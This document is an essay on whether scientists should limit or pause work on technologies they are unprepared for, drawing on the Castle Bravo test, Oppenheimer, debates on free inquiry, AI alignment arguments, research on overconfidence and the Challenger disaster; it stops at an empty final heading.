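# Whether scientists should limit or pause work on powerful technologies they are not prepared for

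## What does it mean to be unprepared for a technology?

Technological restraint is any deliberate limit on developing a technology, from slowing the work to abandoning it. Physicists, biologists and AI developers have debated restraint, and sometimes practised it, when they faced dangers they did not yet know how to handle. The main issue in these debates is preparation, meaning the understanding, tests, safeguards, emergency plans and institutions needed to develop a technology without unacceptable harm.

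A group can prepare at length for a technology and still be unprepared for it, as the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test showed. The United States carried out the test on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it governed as a United Nations trusteeship. Planners expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from a nuclear cloud, landed on inhabited atolls more than 100 miles away and on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. The Americans took three days to evacuate 236 islanders and 28 of their own servicemen.

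Preparing for a test like Bravo has five parts: understanding why the device works, predicting how it could fail, containing a failure, responding to one, and having an institution that can refuse to go ahead. Bravo fell short on all five, some more than others, and its failings were not always the ones usually blamed.

### What was missing at Bikini

Seventy years later, weapons designers still cannot say for certain why the bomb's yield was so much larger than planned. The usual explanation is that its designers treated lithium-7, one of two isotopes, or variants, of lithium in the fuel, as nearly inert when it was not. Bates and Chadwick (2024), physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, say this explanation is false. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, they report that in modern weapons codes lithium-7 accounts for only a small share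 of the yield, and that colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory got similar results with their own codes. The designers did know little about lithium-7, and their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But that gap in their knowledge did not double the yield. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and they doubt that anyone will ever fully establish the cause.

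The surprising yield did not put the islands in danger either. The designers had warned in February that 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely, and the policy of the task force running the test was to protect people against the maximum yield. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), an official history of the fallout, concludes that an explosion of the expected size would have contaminated the same atolls, because the height and width of a mushroom cloud depend only weakly on yield.

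The forecast failed because the planners assumed that debris carried into the stratosphere would stay there, or would sink so slowly that most of its radioactivity would decay on the way down. They therefore calculated the dangerous fallout as if it came from a column 15 miles wide. It actually came from a cloud about 100 miles across, full of coarse coral particles that fell within hours.

The assumption rested mainly on one earlier test, a 10.4-megaton explosion in November 1952 code-named Mike. Monitors could account for only about 5 percent of Mike's debris, and many people took this to mean that the rest was still in the stratosphere. It might equally have fallen into the ocean, where nobody was measuring. Scientists made this point at a meeting on worldwide fallout in December 1953, less than three months before Bravo, but the Bravo forecast still treated fallout from the stratosphere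 as harmless.

The planners cautiously added safety margins. They doubled the period in which they expected dangerous fallout, from 6 hours to 12, allowed for finer particles than earlier studies had suggested, and widened the danger sector by five degrees on each side. None of these margins helped much, because they only increased numbers in a model whose basic picture was wrong.

Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, wrote afterwards that the planners would have stopped the test if they had simply scaled up the fallout from a small surface explosion in Nevada. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that Navy scientists had done this months earlier, and that the result showed the inhabited atolls well clear of the fallout. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a Defense Department agency, so they are hardly neutral, but they reproduce the Navy's plot and it supports their account. A better criticism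 is that the planners had one relevant earlier test, Mike, had failed to find most of its debris, and went ahead without learning where it went.

The task force could contain a 15-megaton explosion in the open air only by choosing the site, the wind and the method of firing. It fired four of the six bombs in the series from barges, partly because an explosion over water throws up less solid debris than one on a reef. It fired Bravo from the reef because the scientists wanted detailed measurements and the instruments needed solid ground. The blast lifted some ten million tons of pulverised coral. The winds were somewhat better on 27 and 28 February, when the device was ready, but the task force had orders not to fire before 1 March.

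The response was worse. Before Mike, the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. For Bravo it planned to evacuate only if fallout arrived, partly because Mike had done no visible harm at a distance and partly to save money. The American Pacific command declined to set aside ships for an evacuation. On the afternoon of 1 March a radiation meter at the weather station on Rongerik atoll went off its scale. Commanders doubted the reading because untrained men had taken it and a survey aircraft had reported no fallout, although the aircraft had not flown near Rongerik. That evening the commanders ordered two more surveys, but both orders sat in the radio room for about twelve hours.

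The servicemen left Rongerik on 2 March, the people of Rongelap on 3 March and the people of Utirik on 4 March. By then the 64 people on Rongelap had received about 130 roentgens, a measure of radiation exposure; the normal limit for task force personnel was 3.9. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the health practitioner on Rongelap, closed the wells on his own initiative. On Ailuk, an atoll with about 400 people, commanders expected exposures well above their own limit and had ships available. They evacuated no one, perhaps because an improvised evacuation would also have been dangerous.

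The task force could delay or cancel tests. It held every shot until it judged the weather suitable, and after Bravo its scientific leaders cancelled another bomb already assembled on site, because Bravo had made the design obsolete and the device might have been the most powerful the country had ever tested. But the people who judged the danger were also under a presidential order to produce a deliverable bomb as early as possible, and they didn't need the agreement of anyone independent of the programme. The Marshallese had no say. In April 1954 their representatives petitioned the United Nations for an end to the tests or, failing that, for every possible precaution. In reply, the United States called the suggestions "eminently reasonable" and defended the tests as serving peace and security, according to the National Security Archive.

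An outside veto still might not have saved Rongelap, because its holder would have seen the same forecast, which showed the islands clear. A veto would have helped only if its holder could have withheld consent until given positive evidence of safety, such as a measurement of where Mike's debris had gone.

### Why the standard rises with the stakes

How much preparation is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of failure may be tolerable in an experiment that could wreck a laboratory bench. If a failure would kill a million people, the same chance means an average of a thousand deaths each time someone runs the experiment. The chance of failure must be lower when the potential harm is greater, which makes it harder to establish that an experiment is safe enough.

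They are harder because the calculation may itself be wrong. Suppose that an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but that one analysis in a hundred contains an error as serious as the one in the Bravo forecast. Most of the remaining danger then lies in the cases where the analysis is wrong, so the one-in-a-million figure offers little reassurance. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) uses Bravo to raise this worry, following the researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. It is a legal study of fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth. Its discussion of Bravo relies on the lithium story, which has not held up. The fallout forecast is a better example because the planners had looked for the danger, calculated it and added margins. Researchers' wider record of overconfidence about their own projects strengthens the worry.

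Engineers usually deal with such errors by building something, watching it fail, finding the cause and building a better one. This worked for the bomb testers after Bravo. Within a week analysts had traced the fallout to the head of the cloud, and for a later test in the series they sampled the open ocean for the first time. The Pacific command enlarged the danger zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles. The public learned less, because Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a shift in the wind, an explanation to which the task force's own weather officers objected.

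The people of Rongelap suffered for that lesson. Workers rebuilt their village and the islanders returned in 1957, but Kunkle and Ristvet have no doubt that the exposure damaged their health, especially the children's. Harm is irreversible when later effort or better knowledge cannot undo it. It can fall on a few people while everyone else recovers and learns, as happened here. In such cases trial and error still works as a method of engineering, but the objection is that some people suffer the harm from which others learn.

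Learning from failure stops working altogether when the failure is an existential catastrophe. *Engineering Existential Risks* (Mitcham, 2021) is about *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny from which there is no recovery. Nobody could apply the lesson afterwards, so developers have to rule out the failure before the first full trial, using theory, smaller experiments and comparisons with natural events. The planners of Mike tried to do this. They asked oceanographers and soil engineers whether the blast could start an undersea landslide and a tsunami, and two scientists studied whether its dust could cool the whole planet. The answers were reassuring and turned out to be right, but they came from reasoning on paper about a kind of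 explosion nobody had seen, and the same method produced the mistaken fallout forecast.

Harm can also become irreparable because the people able to repair it are gone. The philosopher Michael Davis, whose argument Mitcham takes up, thinks that engineers can plan as engineers for only two or three generations, roughly as long as they can count on competent successors. He concludes that they should refuse to work on projects like Yucca Mountain, the proposed burial site for American nuclear waste. This conclusion is harder to accept than the premise, because the waste already exists and will need competent engineers for just as long if it stays above ground.

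### The forms of restraint

People who call for restraint can mean very different things by it. From mildest to strongest, the main forms are these:

- A slower pace keeps the work going while giving safeguards time to catch up. Ord favours this if wisdom cannot grow fast enough to match humanity's power, and describes it as "pressing more lightly on the accelerator".
- Conditions allow the work to proceed only when its developers have met stated requirements. The wind rules at Bikini were conditions, and Bravo met them, which shows how much depends on choosing the right ones.
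- A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of work, by one group or many.
- A moratorium is a pause that a field agrees on or an authority orders, usually with conditions for ending it. Biologists called for one in 1974 on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.
- Permanent renunciation means giving a technology up for good. Ord rejects it for technology as a whole, because a permanent freeze would probably itself be an existential catastrophe. His reasoning does not rule out renouncing a particular weapon.

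Any proposal to limit or pause work has to specify who stops, what they stop doing, and what would end the stop. The arguments over nuclear testing after Bravo show why. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium, arguing that the Soviet Union could break it and wipe out the American lead. Their objection was about who would stop, since a moratorium would bind only a side that kept its word. The treaty that followed in 1963 was narrower in what it stopped, banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but leaving underground testing legal.

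The conditions for ending a pause tend to get the least attention, though they may matter most. Without an agreed test for ending it, a pause can become a permanent ban that nobody voted for, or lapse as soon as the participants lose patience. "Until it is safe" works as a test only if somebody can say what evidence would count and who will judge it. For Bravo, a workable pause might have halted large surface explosions until monitors had measured where the debris from one came down, though taking that measurement would probably have required another explosion, over emptier ocean or with the islanders moved out first.

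If scientists can develop a powerful technology but are not prepared for it, should they limit or stop the work, and for how long? One answer is to go ahead and correct errors as they appear, since people learn from experience what they miss in planning. Another is to proceed only after the developers have met conditions fixed in advance. A stricter answer is to stop the work until preparation has caught up, however long that takes. The strictest is that some technologies should never be built.

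## Is a call for restraint a call against knowledge?

A limit on developing a technology usually stops some research too, so critics often accuse people who propose one of opposing knowledge. The charge is serious because the arguments for free inquiry are good. A case for restraint has to be consistent with those arguments or show why something else outweighs them.

### The case for free inquiry

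John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that people lose something whenever an authority silences an opinion. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is partly true, they lose whatever the accepted view leaves out. If it is false, they forget their reasons for the accepted view because they never have to defend it. Mill was writing about opinions, but his reasoning also applies to research. A field that stops studying a technology may also stop learning how dangerous it is.

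In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist turned philosopher, defended free inquiry by comparing scientists to a group assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in a hurry. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of the pieces will fit together. If they all work in sight of one another, each can see what the others have just fitted and look for the next step. A director in charge of every move would limit the group to what one person could notice. He argued that scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's published results, and that no one can steer the work towards the useful parts of the picture without having seen it finished.

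In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Einstein could not possibly have foreseen this when he started work half a century earlier. Polanyi concluded that "you can kill or mutilate" the advance of science but cannot shape it.

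The example is weaker than it looks. In January 1945 many people at Los Alamos knew exactly how they were using nuclear physics, and Polanyi and Russell did not know because the project was secret. Polanyi also says that he has "merely set aside" the work of industrial and government laboratories, where people build most dangerous technologies. Márta Fehér notes that he distinguished pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which seeks useful knowledge. His argument from unpredictability is strong for research whose uses nobody can foresee, like Einstein's, but it gives little support to a project whose leaders already know what they are building. It is also only an argument against steering science, and Polanyi accepted that a society could stop whole branches of it, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics. Hartl (2012) similarly argues in *Michael Polanyi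 on Freedom of Science* that Polanyi's warnings deserve attention but his main conclusions need moderating.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos during the war, made the most quoted defence of free inquiry by someone who had built a weapon. He spoke to the laboratory's scientists on 2 November 1945, less than three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in a speech Los Alamos later reprinted as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He listed the motives people had given for joining the project: fear that the enemy would get the bomb first, curiosity, adventure, and hope that the world would deal with the problem sooner if it saw the weapon. He said the more basic reason was that the work was "an organic necessity", because scientists believe it is "good to find out how the world works" and good to give humanity "the greatest possible power to control the world".

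Believing that it is good to find out how the world works is different from believing that it is good to give people more power, and Oppenheimer's speech shows why the two need separating. He had already told his audience that the bomb was "not an idea", that it contained nothing revolutionary, and that he did not feel they had learned very much from it in a deep sense. Two weeks later, in a talk published as *Atomic Weapons* (1946), he said again that the work had produced "little of fundamental discovery". By his own account, then, the value of finding out how the world works does little to justify building the bomb. The project mostly added power, and the case for giving people more power depends on what they are likely to do with it.

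Oppenheimer thought secrecy struck at the root of science, but he too believed that science could stay open while development was restricted. In the same speech he suggested an international arrangement requiring that countries exchange scientists and students, that a joint commission develop peaceful uses of atomic energy, and that "no bombs be made". He wanted everyone to treat the plan as temporary and to reconsider it within a year or two.

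### Three objections and a test

Critics of a line of research may be making any of three objections, and their opponents often answer the wrong one.

- The objection to knowledge is that people should not know some things, even if nobody ever acts on them.
- The objection to the product is that people should not make some things, however well they understand them.
- The objection to haste is that people should not make this thing yet, because they overrate their grasp of it.

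One way to tell what a critic objects to is to ask whether they would accept the work if its developers were prepared in every respect, from understanding the technology to answering to an institution that could refuse permission. If they would, they object to haste; otherwise, they object to the product or to the knowledge. A critic who objects only to the product would accept someone working out how to make it, provided that nobody made it.

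Only the objection to knowledge conflicts directly with the case for free inquiry. Someone who objects to haste usually wants more knowledge, and wants it earlier.

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to a product of research rather than to the research itself. In *The Case Against Perfection*, a 2004 essay that he expanded into a book in 2007, he criticised the use of genetic engineering to design children or enhance athletes. He assumed for the sake of argument that the techniques were safe, so more safety testing would not answer his objection. He objected to a drive to mastery, which he thought would destroy people's sense that their talents are partly a gift. He argued that parents who could choose their children's traits would be blamed for choosing badly, and that successful people who no longer saw their abilities as luck would feel they owed less to the unlucky.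 He supported medicine and embryonic stem cell research because he thought healing people did not express the same ambition as redesigning them. Critics doubt that anyone can draw that line cleanly, since vaccines also give people abilities that nature did not.

Bill Joy's case is harder to classify. Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the *Wired* magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He feared them more than nuclear weapons because they might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", which he said meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Preparation by responsible developers would not satisfy him, because he also worried about everyone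 else who might learn the method, and he thought that some proposed defences, such as protective swarms of tiny machines, would be dangerous too.

Joy therefore does object to knowledge, but only because he thought it was most of what a killer would need in these fields. Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. That reply works better against a critic of haste than against Joy, because guidelines help when the danger comes from careless researchers, and Joy also worried about people who would ignore them.

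Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the clearest objection to haste. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody should now build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Their chapter *An Alchemy, Not a Science* is about AI companies' attempts at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

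Alchemists could distil, dissolve and purify substances, and they wrote down recipes that worked. But they had no theory of why one substance turns into another, so they could not tell that their methods would never make gold. Soares describes AI in similar terms in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Early researchers tried and failed to develop a working theory of cognition, and most of their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand the result as a mind. Intelligence does not protect people from this kind of ignorance. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and say he poisoned himself with mercury in the process.

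Soares and Yudkowsky call for restraint because they think people know too little about AI. Soares says that researchers who study how AI models work inside are helping to found a future science of artificial minds, and Yudkowsky started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 in order to build superintelligence. So full preparation ought to satisfy them, at least in principle.

It is unclear what would count as being prepared. Yudkowsky and Soares admire bridge engineers, who they say generally aim for a chance of serious failure below one in 100,000 over fifty years. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, discusses delaying superintelligence everywhere until alignment "has been guaranteed". A guarantee is a stricter standard, and perhaps nobody could ever meet it. Soares says that without a mature science of AI, it would be prohibitively difficult to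 build an organisation that could reliably tell real solutions from fake ones. If so, nobody could certify that preparation was complete, and the pause would last until the science matured.

Critics have also attacked the comparison with alchemy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. A reviewer for Lawfare writes that the book's thesis depends on three questions it does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The comparison is also imperfect because alchemists never made gold, whereas AI developers do get models to follow instructions most of the time. The doubt is whether that good behaviour will last in untested situations. If AI really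 is at the stage of alchemy, the lack of a theory should also make people less sure that disaster is certain, so the comparison supports waiting much better than it supports the book's prediction of disaster.

### Where knowing and making overlap

The test assumes that people can learn about a technology without making it, which was largely true of the atomic bomb. Time magazine's *Expiation*, a report on scientists' sense of guilt, quotes Oppenheimer as writing that the decisive physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals". Physicists discovered fission and published their results before anyone started a bomb project, so a government could in principle have allowed the physics and refused the bomb.

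The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that the separation between thought and action was disappearing in science. In *Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest* (1976), he argued that thinkers had won their freedom on the understanding that thought alone does not affect other people. Because modern scientists learn by acting on the world, he thought society may judge their experiments as it judges other actions. The decision to fire Castle Bravo from a reef to get better measurements is an example.

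Mill would probably have agreed with Jonas here. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because that would be starting a riot.

In AI the overlap is greater still. Developers who want to know what a larger model can do have to train it, which leaves them with a working model that anyone with the file can copy and run, whereas a bomb test destroys the bomb. Even research intended purely for safety may not be separable from work on capabilities because, as Soares says, most work that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) describes the general problem that deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both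 to improve it and to damage it.

Supporters of a pause on training the largest models should therefore admit that it would stop some learning, though researchers could still study existing models, train smaller ones and work on theory. Medical ethics committees forbid some ways of studying the human body, and few people think this makes them hostile to medicine. It is harder to tell whether the permitted methods can answer the questions that matter, since a small model may not show the behaviour that makes a large one dangerous.

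Knowledge can also do harm after the experiment is over. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper describes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb, and idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable person to start work. The idea in 1939 that fission might make a bomb was an idea hazard. The paper also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone points out which of many known facts is useful to an attacker, as a public warning like Joy's can do.

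Bostrom's examples make the objection to knowledge more respectable than the old idea of forbidden fruit, because the harm comes from identifiable people doing identifiable things. In many cases, full preparation would remove the objection. A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer, wait for a repair, and then publish, so the objection is only to publishing early. A blueprint for a bomb is different, because no repair can protect cities from it. Bostrom also pointed out that the best reason for an almost absolute commitment to free inquiry might itself be an information hazard, since exceptions could wear away fragile habits of seeking and telling the truth. He did not conclude that governments should censor science.

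Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, went further and denied that scientists have a general right to inquire. His main example in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) was research into whether biological differences explain the lower social position of some groups. He assumed that people in a society already prejudiced against a group will tend to overrate evidence that confirms the prejudice, and will treat the group worse if they accept it, while evidence against the prejudice will change little. On those assumptions the research is likely to harm people who are already badly off, and Kitcher held that scientists then have a moral duty not to do it. He opposed a legal ban because it would let supporters of the research present themselves as victims of suppression.

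Much depends on whether Kitcher's assumptions are true of a given society, and Mill would have asked who is fit to judge that. But Kitcher's objection also passes the test for haste, because his reason for holding back would disappear if the prejudice did. In his example, the public is less prepared than the scientists.

### What scientists already leave alone

Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) found in *Forbidden Knowledge* that scientists already face limits on what they study, so a call for restraint would not introduce the first ones. In 2002 and 2003 they interviewed 41 of the 95 researchers they had approached at leading American university departments. They were 10 sociologists, 9 microbiologists, 9 researchers on drugs and alcohol, 6 industrial psychologists, 6 neuroscientists and one computer scientist. The original plan was a survey, but ten pilot interviews showed that few scientists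 could readily remember research they had decided not to do.

Nearly half of the 41 researchers felt constrained by formal controls such as regulations and university guidelines. They generally agreed that these controls gave important protection but disagreed about particular policies. To the authors' surprise, the researchers felt more affected by informal pressure. Some 42 percent described attacks on their own work. Several had chosen to study yeast or mice instead of dogs because they feared animal rights activists, and one wanted to "lunatic-proof" his or her life as far as possible. Many learned that a subject was off limits only after publishing on it. One respondent described what seemed to be an unwritten rule, that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen".

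The sample was small and came from fields chosen because they were likely to be controversial, so the percentages can't be generalised to all scientists. Later work reached similar conclusions, however. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 researchers and surveyed 82 after a political dispute over federally funded research on subjects such as sex and drug use. Scientific American reported that more than half of those surveyed left words such as "gay" or "needle exchange" out of their funding requests. Cory Clark, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and 38 co-authors concluded in 2023 that scientists themselves often drive censorship in science. Their motives include self-protection, kindness to colleagues and concern for society, according to Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023).

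Most of this restraint has little to do with preparation. Choosing yeast over dogs to avoid threats protects only the researcher, and it is close to what Mill feared when he argued that social pressure could suppress opinions as effectively as law. The rule about pathogens does concern a real danger, but an unspoken rule has no stated scope and no one to enforce it. Kempner and her co-authors observe that formal limits also bias science but are relatively visible, so people can argue about them and change them. On that reasoning, an open moratorium with published terms and a review date does less damage to free inquiry than an unspoken agreement to avoid the work.

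### How curiosity turns into haste

Oppenheimer returned to the motives of scientists in April 1954, when a board was holding closed hearings on whether to restore his security clearance, which the Atomic Energy Commission had suspended. The Commission revoked the clearance that June, a decision that the Department of Energy vacated in 2022. One issue at the hearings was the hydrogen bomb, which a committee he chaired had advised in 1949 against developing. The board wanted to know why his opposition had later faded.

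Oppenheimer testified on 13 April that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they "go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Three days later he said that the 1949 design for the hydrogen bomb had been "a tortured thing", so one could argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it. By 1951, he said, physicists had found a far better design, and the programme had become "technically so sweet" that this argument stopped. They then faced only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon once they had it.

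The bomb's expected effects on a city were no better in 1951 than in 1949. The new design showed that the bomb would work, and people then stopped asking whether they should build it, although an elegant design is not evidence that they should. The pleasure Oppenheimer describes is ordinary scientific curiosity, the same motive he had praised in 1945. It turns into haste when a promising solution leads researchers to build first and consider the consequences later.

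He gave this account while defending himself before a hostile board, and he had every reason to make his change of mind sound natural. The sweet design also did not start the programme, since President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, when the design was still poor. The testimony is therefore better evidence of why informed opposition faded than of why the work began.

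## How do researchers misjudge the difficulty and danger of their own work?

The objection to haste rests on the factual claim that researchers overestimate how well they understand what they are building. Psychologists and physicists have measured such overconfidence many times, though mostly in tasks that endangered nobody. There is good evidence of overconfidence about time, cost and the accuracy of measurements. There is much less evidence about the chance of disaster, because disasters are rare and few people write down a probability beforehand.

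### Late theses and opera houses

The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long or how hard one's own project will be, even when one knows that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who still had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than 30 percent met their own best estimate. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given on the assumption that everything would go as badly as possible.

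The students' forecasts were too early, but they ranked the theses well. Students who forecast a longer job did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77. In a second study, of 104 students with ordinary tasks to finish, those told that someone would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others, so wanting to look good does not seem to explain the error. For academic work, the students were on average 74 percent sure of meeting their predicted date, but they met it 37 percent of the time.

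In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7 percent were about how earlier projects had gone, and 3 percent were about what might go wrong. Psychologists call this the inside view, in which the planner imagines the steps of this project instead of asking how long such projects usually take. When the students recalled earlier delays, they tended to blame outside causes that were unlikely to recur. Students who mentioned the past were not significantly more accurate, so the recordings alone do not prove that the inside view causes people to predict too early. A fourth study gives better evidence, because the bias disappeared when the researchers made students connect past experience with the new prediction. In a fifth, people predicting when someone else would finish guessed too late.

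Large engineering projects have the same problem at greater expense. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management at Oxford, reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that nine in ten very large projects go over budget. The Channel Tunnel cost 80 percent more than planned, and the Sydney Opera House 1,400 percent more. Overruns had not shrunk in the 70 years covered by his comparable data. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that 8.5 percent of projects finish both on budget and on time.

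Some underestimates are deliberate. Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters may understate costs to win approval, which thesis students have no reason to do. Records of past projects help an honest planner, but a dishonest one needs an outside check. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that overruns on computing projects follow a power law, in which most are modest and a few are enormous. A planner who budgets for the average overrun will therefore have far too little for the worst projects.

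AI research began with an optimistic plan. In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study of artificial intelligence by ten people at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these goals in a summer.

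The Dartmouth proposal was a funding application that promised progress on at least one problem, so it is unfair to retell it, as people often do, as a promise to solve AI in one summer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did bring a program to Dartmouth that could prove theorems in logic. But the founders badly misjudged the size of the whole task, since machines took more than sixty years to use language well. Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do is a clearer example of the planning fallacy. The proposal also put self-improvement on the summer's agenda without mentioning how to control a machine that could improve itself.

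### Error bars that were too small

Physicists publish measurements with error bars, the range in which they think the true value probably lies. Later, better measurements can show whether they judged their uncertainty well. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff ran this check on several physical constants in a 1986 paper, reprinted in 2002 as *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*. They found the error bars too small for every constant but one, according to Monwhea Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. The exception was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which everyone expected to equal one. Those results were so close to one that there was only a 1 in 200 chance of it happening by luck, so the experimenters probably steered towards the answer they expected.

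The best-known case is the measurement of the speed of light. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, which differs from his by four times his stated error. Birge had good reasons for confidence, because physicists using different methods had arrived at nearly the same figure. In 1957 he noted that eight results from six investigators had agreed about twice as well as their error estimates implied they should. He concluded that an investigator whose result is far from the accepted value searches for mistakes until it comes close, and "then he stops!" (quoted in Isaac, 2022, *Escape from Zanzibar*).

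Engineers outside the field helped expose the error. During the Second World War, British engineers guiding bombers by radar found that the official speed of light gave systematically wrong positions, and that a higher value mostly corrected them. After the war, an American surveyor, Carl Aslakson, found the same discrepancy while measuring distances by radar.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and counted how often they disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. If scientists judged their errors correctly and those errors followed a bell curve, this would happen about six times in ten million. It happened in 2 percent of comparisons in medicine, 2.4 percent in particle physics and 7.8 percent for seven fundamental constants. The extra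 attention given to important quantities did not seem to reduce these disagreements.

Scientists who believe that the old errors are understood and the new error bars are sound may still be wrong. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) notes that the leading specialists of the 1970s were equally sure of their measurements of how fast the universe expands, and later work proved that they had understated their errors. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether other laboratories would be able to repeat published experiments. Experts were more overconfident about the studies they knew better, and in general they did no better than trainees, though there were hints that the most cited researchers forecast more accurately.

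These results show that when a careful expert is very confident, any error most likely comes from something the expert has not thought of. A calculation that a disaster has a tiny probability depends on that kind of confidence. The results do not show that scientists are careless about danger, since an error of 0.005 percent in the speed of light harms nobody.

### The space shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers had estimated the chance of a disaster before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-ring seals had failed in one of its booster rockets. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman pointed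 out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Both estimates could easily be checked against earlier rocket flights, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early mistakes that designers later fixed, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The shuttle flew 135 missions in all and lost two, so the engineers' figure was about right and management's was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

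But engineering expertise did not guarantee an accurate estimate. For the shuttle's main engines, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. People tended to give lower estimates when they had more to lose from a high one. Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers sincerely believed their figure or were trying to reassure the government that funded them.

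NASA had seen hot gas erode the O-rings on earlier flights. Because the deepest erosion was only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety margin.

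### Why the errors persist

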